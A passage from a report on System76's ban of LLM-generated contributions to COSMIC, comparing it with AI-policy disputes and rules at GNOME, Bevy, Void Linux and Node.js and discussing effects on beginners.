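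Day replied on 7 December in *On the AI RFC* (Day, 2026), saying that the comment had made three requests: to consider the effect on corporate support and consult GNOME's partners about it, to consult the community more actively, and to include more examples of other projects' policies. Day had meant the consultation with partners to inform the RFC, not to overrule it. The comment was a personal opinion, and the Foundation has no position on AI policy. Day called the suggestion of orders from Red Hat, the employer in question, "entirely false", but accepted that an interim executive director can't fully "swap hats" in such a discussion, and apologised for handling it badly.

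The two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests. In both, Day raised the question of corporate support, and Day admits that some of the points leaned towards a more permissive policy. The accounts differ over whether Day wanted the partners consulted before anyone opened the RFC or during it, and over what an executive director can say as an ordinary member.

Day confirms that "a number of volunteers" stepped back over the RFC, but doesn't say how many or which side each was on. GNOME lost contributors without adopting any restriction, and at least one of them had wanted one, so a project can lose people by not restricting LLMs as well as by banning them. COSMIC's ban gives people who share Bassi's views a reason to stay, although such people may be less common among System76's contributors than among GNOME's.

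### Bevy's ban and its replacement

Maintainers of the Rust game engine Bevy voted to ban all AI-generated contributions because of concerns about quality, ethics and legal risk. In the history attached to Bevy's current *AI Policy*, they write that the ban "didn't go very well". They cite GCC's policy as one inspiration for the replacement, so they probably settled the new rules no earlier than the summer of 2026.

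The ban worked well in the simplest cases, where a new contributor admitted using AI and the code was bad. But nobody could prove whether some other submissions were AI-generated. Reviewers had to choose between accusing somebody on very little evidence and accepting a denial they couldn't check. An honest person who was wrongly accused could lose their work and their standing in the community. The maintainers found this emotionally exhausting, and it did not save them time, which had been one of their goals.

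They also concluded that they were "punishing" disclosure of AI use rather than the use itself. Even if nobody hid their AI use, the temptation to hide it troubled people, and supporters of the ban worried about what was getting past it.

Bevy now tolerates careful use of AI for code if the contributor discloses it and understands every line. It still bans AI-generated art and other media, and AI-written documentation, descriptions and conversation. Contributors may use AI for translation or accessibility if they include the original text. Nobody has to review AI-assisted work, use AI tools or join a discussion about them. People may not harass others for using AI or suggest that everyone will have to use it. The maintainers hope these protections will let both groups keep working together.

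Bevy's experience is the most relevant to COSMIC because its maintainers describe the daily work of enforcing a ban. This is their own account, though, and it gives no figures for contributions or review time under either rule. Soller's complaint about newcomers sounds like the kind of case Bevy could handle easily, but those cases were easy partly because the contributor had disclosed AI use, which COSMIC's ban now discourages.

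System76 could avoid much of Bevy's trouble by challenging pull requests of doubtful origin only when there is clear evidence of LLM use. The ban would then exclude less LLM-generated content than its wording implies.

### Who left Void Linux

In September 2026, 113 packages in Void Linux, an independent distribution, lost their maintainer over the project's AI policy. The maintainer, Andrea Brancaleoni, was a long-time contributor who used AI and objected to how the project applied its restrictions.

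Around 12 September, while preparing Void for a new version of the programming language Go, Brancaleoni posted a list of packages that no longer built with it and an analysis of the changes in Go responsible. stuzer (2026) describes the exchange that followed in *113 пакетов в Void Linux остались без сопровождения*. A member of Void's core team asked how Brancaleoni had produced the analysis, and Brancaleoni said they had used a coding agent. The member refused to read through AI-generated text and quoted the rules, which require people to write code, documentation, issues, comments and descriptions themselves. Brancaleoni answered that the text was easy to follow and that they vouched for it. The member replied that vouching for it made no difference. Brancaleoni responded with a thumbs-up and gave up maintaining all 113 packages.

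The packages include Kubernetes, Terraform and Docker's command-line tool, which many professional developers use. Void did not remove them. Linuxiac's *113 Void Linux Packages Orphaned Following AI Policy Dispute* (2026) explains that "orphaned" means only that a package has no designated maintainer and that somebody else can take it over. Brancaleoni alone maintained all 113 and had not necessarily used AI on any of them.

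Void's policy closely resembles the one for Pop!_OS. It lets people use AI for research but not submit the resulting text. A core team member applied it as written to a regular contributor whose analysis might have been useful. This spared someone from reading the analysis, but Void also lost the contributor, who maintained the packages in question.

System76 could face the same choice with a trusted contributor, although it relies less on outsiders for maintenance than Void does.

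### Node.js and an insider's pull request

Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, mainly on servers. In early 2026, a member of its technical steering committee submitted a 19,000-line pull request that Claude Code had generated. Yang and colleagues report that more than 80 developers then signed a petition for a project-wide ban on AI-assisted contributions.

The person who sent the pull request sat on the steering committee, which helps run the project, so a limit on newcomers would not have stopped it. A maintainer could reasonably have objected to its length alone, but the petitioners wanted to ban the use of LLMs.

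The Node.js petition shows opposition but doesn't show that anyone left, and signing a petition is much easier than giving up a role in a project. Still, it suggests that project leaders can upset contributors by what they do with LLMs. COSMIC's declaration has no exemption for employees, which should help System76 avoid such resentment. If staff turned out to be merging long LLM-written changes while volunteers could not submit ten LLM-written lines, the resentment could be worse than at Node.js.

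### A company's decision and a community's

System76 could change its rules without anybody else's agreement, and neither Linuxiac nor OpenNET mentions a public draft or a consultation.

GNOME's procedure for decisions like this was less than three months old when Bassi used it. Linuxiac's *GNOME Moves to Formalize Major Project Decisions with New RFC Process* (2026) reported on 5 September that the procedure was in its final comment period. For the AI policy, GNOME treated every Foundation member as a stakeholder. Anyone could raise a concern, and the proposer was supposed to revise the text in response. This gives people a fair hearing, but it also puts a lot of work and criticism on one volunteer. Bassi had planned to collect the procedural concerns after a birthday weekend and address them in the text, but gave up first.

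A single project within a community can adopt a ban as quickly as a company can. In 2025, a developer of the image viewer Loupe merged its ban and then announced it in *Loupe no longer allows generative AI contributions*, adding that they would favour a similar policy for all official GNOME software. Loupe, a small project, could make that decision in a day, but GNOME as a whole has not managed to agree on a ban, even with an opt-out for projects that disagreed.

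Agreeing on a rule doesn't guarantee that it will work. Bevy's maintainers voted for their ban, but its problems began when reviewers had to apply it. System76 has avoided the kind of public argument that hurt KDE and GNOME, but deciding on its ban alone doesn't make a doubtful pull request any easier to judge.

Deciding alone also has drawbacks. Contributors could not ask about translated descriptions or editor autocompletion before the rule took effect, and a short consultation might have settled both. Someone who dislikes a GNOME proposal can argue against it before it is adopted, but someone who dislikes COSMIC's rule can only complain on Reddit, fork the project, or stop contributing. Most would stop contributing, without attracting news coverage, so the lack of a public dispute at COSMIC is weak evidence that contributors are content.

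GNOME depends on several organisations for money and staff, so its members had to consider whether a restriction would put those organisations off. System76 pays for most of COSMIC's development, so it had less reason to worry about backers. COSMIC's contributors also know that a company runs the project, and may not expect as much say in its rules as a GNOME volunteer would.

### Reactions to COSMIC's rule

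Public reactions were few and mostly friendly. Under a report of the ban on OpenNET, a Russian-language news site, one reader wrote that they were starting to respect System76. Another praised the company for thinking, and said they had recently switched to COSMIC and found it comfortable to use. A third was rude about both COSMIC's developers and people who use AI. None of these readers claimed to have contributed code.

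Gloor's list for people who want to keep AI-generated code off their computers now includes Pop!_OS, which may bring COSMIC some users. Some of the list's readers may buy a System76 laptop or report a bug. A few may eventually send a patch, but there is no sign yet that any have.

There is also no public evidence that contributions have changed since October. System76 does not appear to have published any figures since the ban. COSMIC's releases have continued, from version 1.9 around the time of the ban to 1.12. But employees write much of the code, so releases would probably stay regular even if outside contributions had fallen sharply.

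System76 could find out fairly easily by counting how many first-time contributors sent pull requests each month before and after the change, how many of those requests it merged, and how many of those contributors came back. The last number would take longest to collect, because a newcomer who arrived in November has barely had time to return. October's figures would also be hard to compare with other months', because Hacktoberfest, an annual online event, encourages people to send pull requests to open-source projects that month. If newcomers sent half as many pull requests but COSMIC merged as many as before, the ban would have done what Soller wanted.

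### Beginners

Beginners have traditionally learned by sending imperfect work and letting a maintainer help them fix it. A maintainer called betatim describes how this has changed in *What does it mean to be a project that is welcoming to newcomers?*, a discussion among developers of scientific Python software. Projects used to write tutorials for newcomers and mentor them, and maintainers were excited to help with a pull request that had a lot missing. Now somebody can produce one like that with an AI tool in five minutes, and betatim feels that projects have become less welcoming to such work.

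A ban could help restore some of that welcome. If reviewers believe a clumsy patch is a beginner's own work, they have more reason to explain what is wrong with it. The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* of Adélie Linux, a small distribution, asks people not to default to AI tools unless they know the project and the project knows them, partly because unfamiliar AI-assisted submissions reduce its ability to mentor new contributors. KDE gives similar advice to beginners in Google Summer of Code, which pays them to work on open-source projects. According to a post in *How much vibe coding is being used*, participants must write proposals, commit messages and merge request descriptions in their own words, because KDE would rather talk to a human being, even one whose English is poor.

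Graham thinks an expert can use LLMs to automate tedious work and end up with what they would have written by hand, but that irresponsible use by somebody who is still learning is "a disaster" for their expertise. betatim's later experiments fit this view. After some weeks of working with AI tools, betatim found that the tools did much better when the user supplied design constraints, such as which patterns to follow and what not to break. Unlike a project's maintainers, first-time contributors usually don't know these constraints.

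Part of the problem predates LLMs. Another participant in the discussion, who works on the widely used scientific libraries NumPy and SciPy, said that those projects had received too many one-off contributions for years. The participant suspected that people who start with an issue labelled "good first issue" are less likely than others to become maintainers, but admitted that this would be hard to prove. In their experience, promising newcomers come because they care about a particular problem, and it is best to offer them mentoring after they have made a few solid contributions. COSMIC could offer such mentoring with or without a ban.

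The ban also excludes some potential contributors. A contributor who had used AI to speed up two scientific Python libraries argued in the same discussion that projects should set a quality bar and accept whatever meets it. That person's code would now be unwelcome at COSMIC, however good it was. On a strict reading, the ban also covers a description that a beginner had an LLM translate. Adélie and Bevy make some allowance for translation and accessibility, and System76 could add a similar exception without inviting unplanned features.

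Beginners can still ask an LLM to explain how COSMIC Files sorts names and then write the fix themselves. That may be better practice for someone who wants to learn Rust than submitting an agent's version. Someone who only wants the names in the right order may decide not to bother, and COSMIC would then lose a small fix but probably not a future maintainer.

Whether the contributors who stay learn more depends on how System76 uses the time it saves. The company says it prioritizes core contributors and experienced developers, so newcomers who write all their own code may still wait a long time for a reply. A beginner who relies on an LLM can publish an applet through cosmic-flatpak instead, but would miss most of what a code review teaches.
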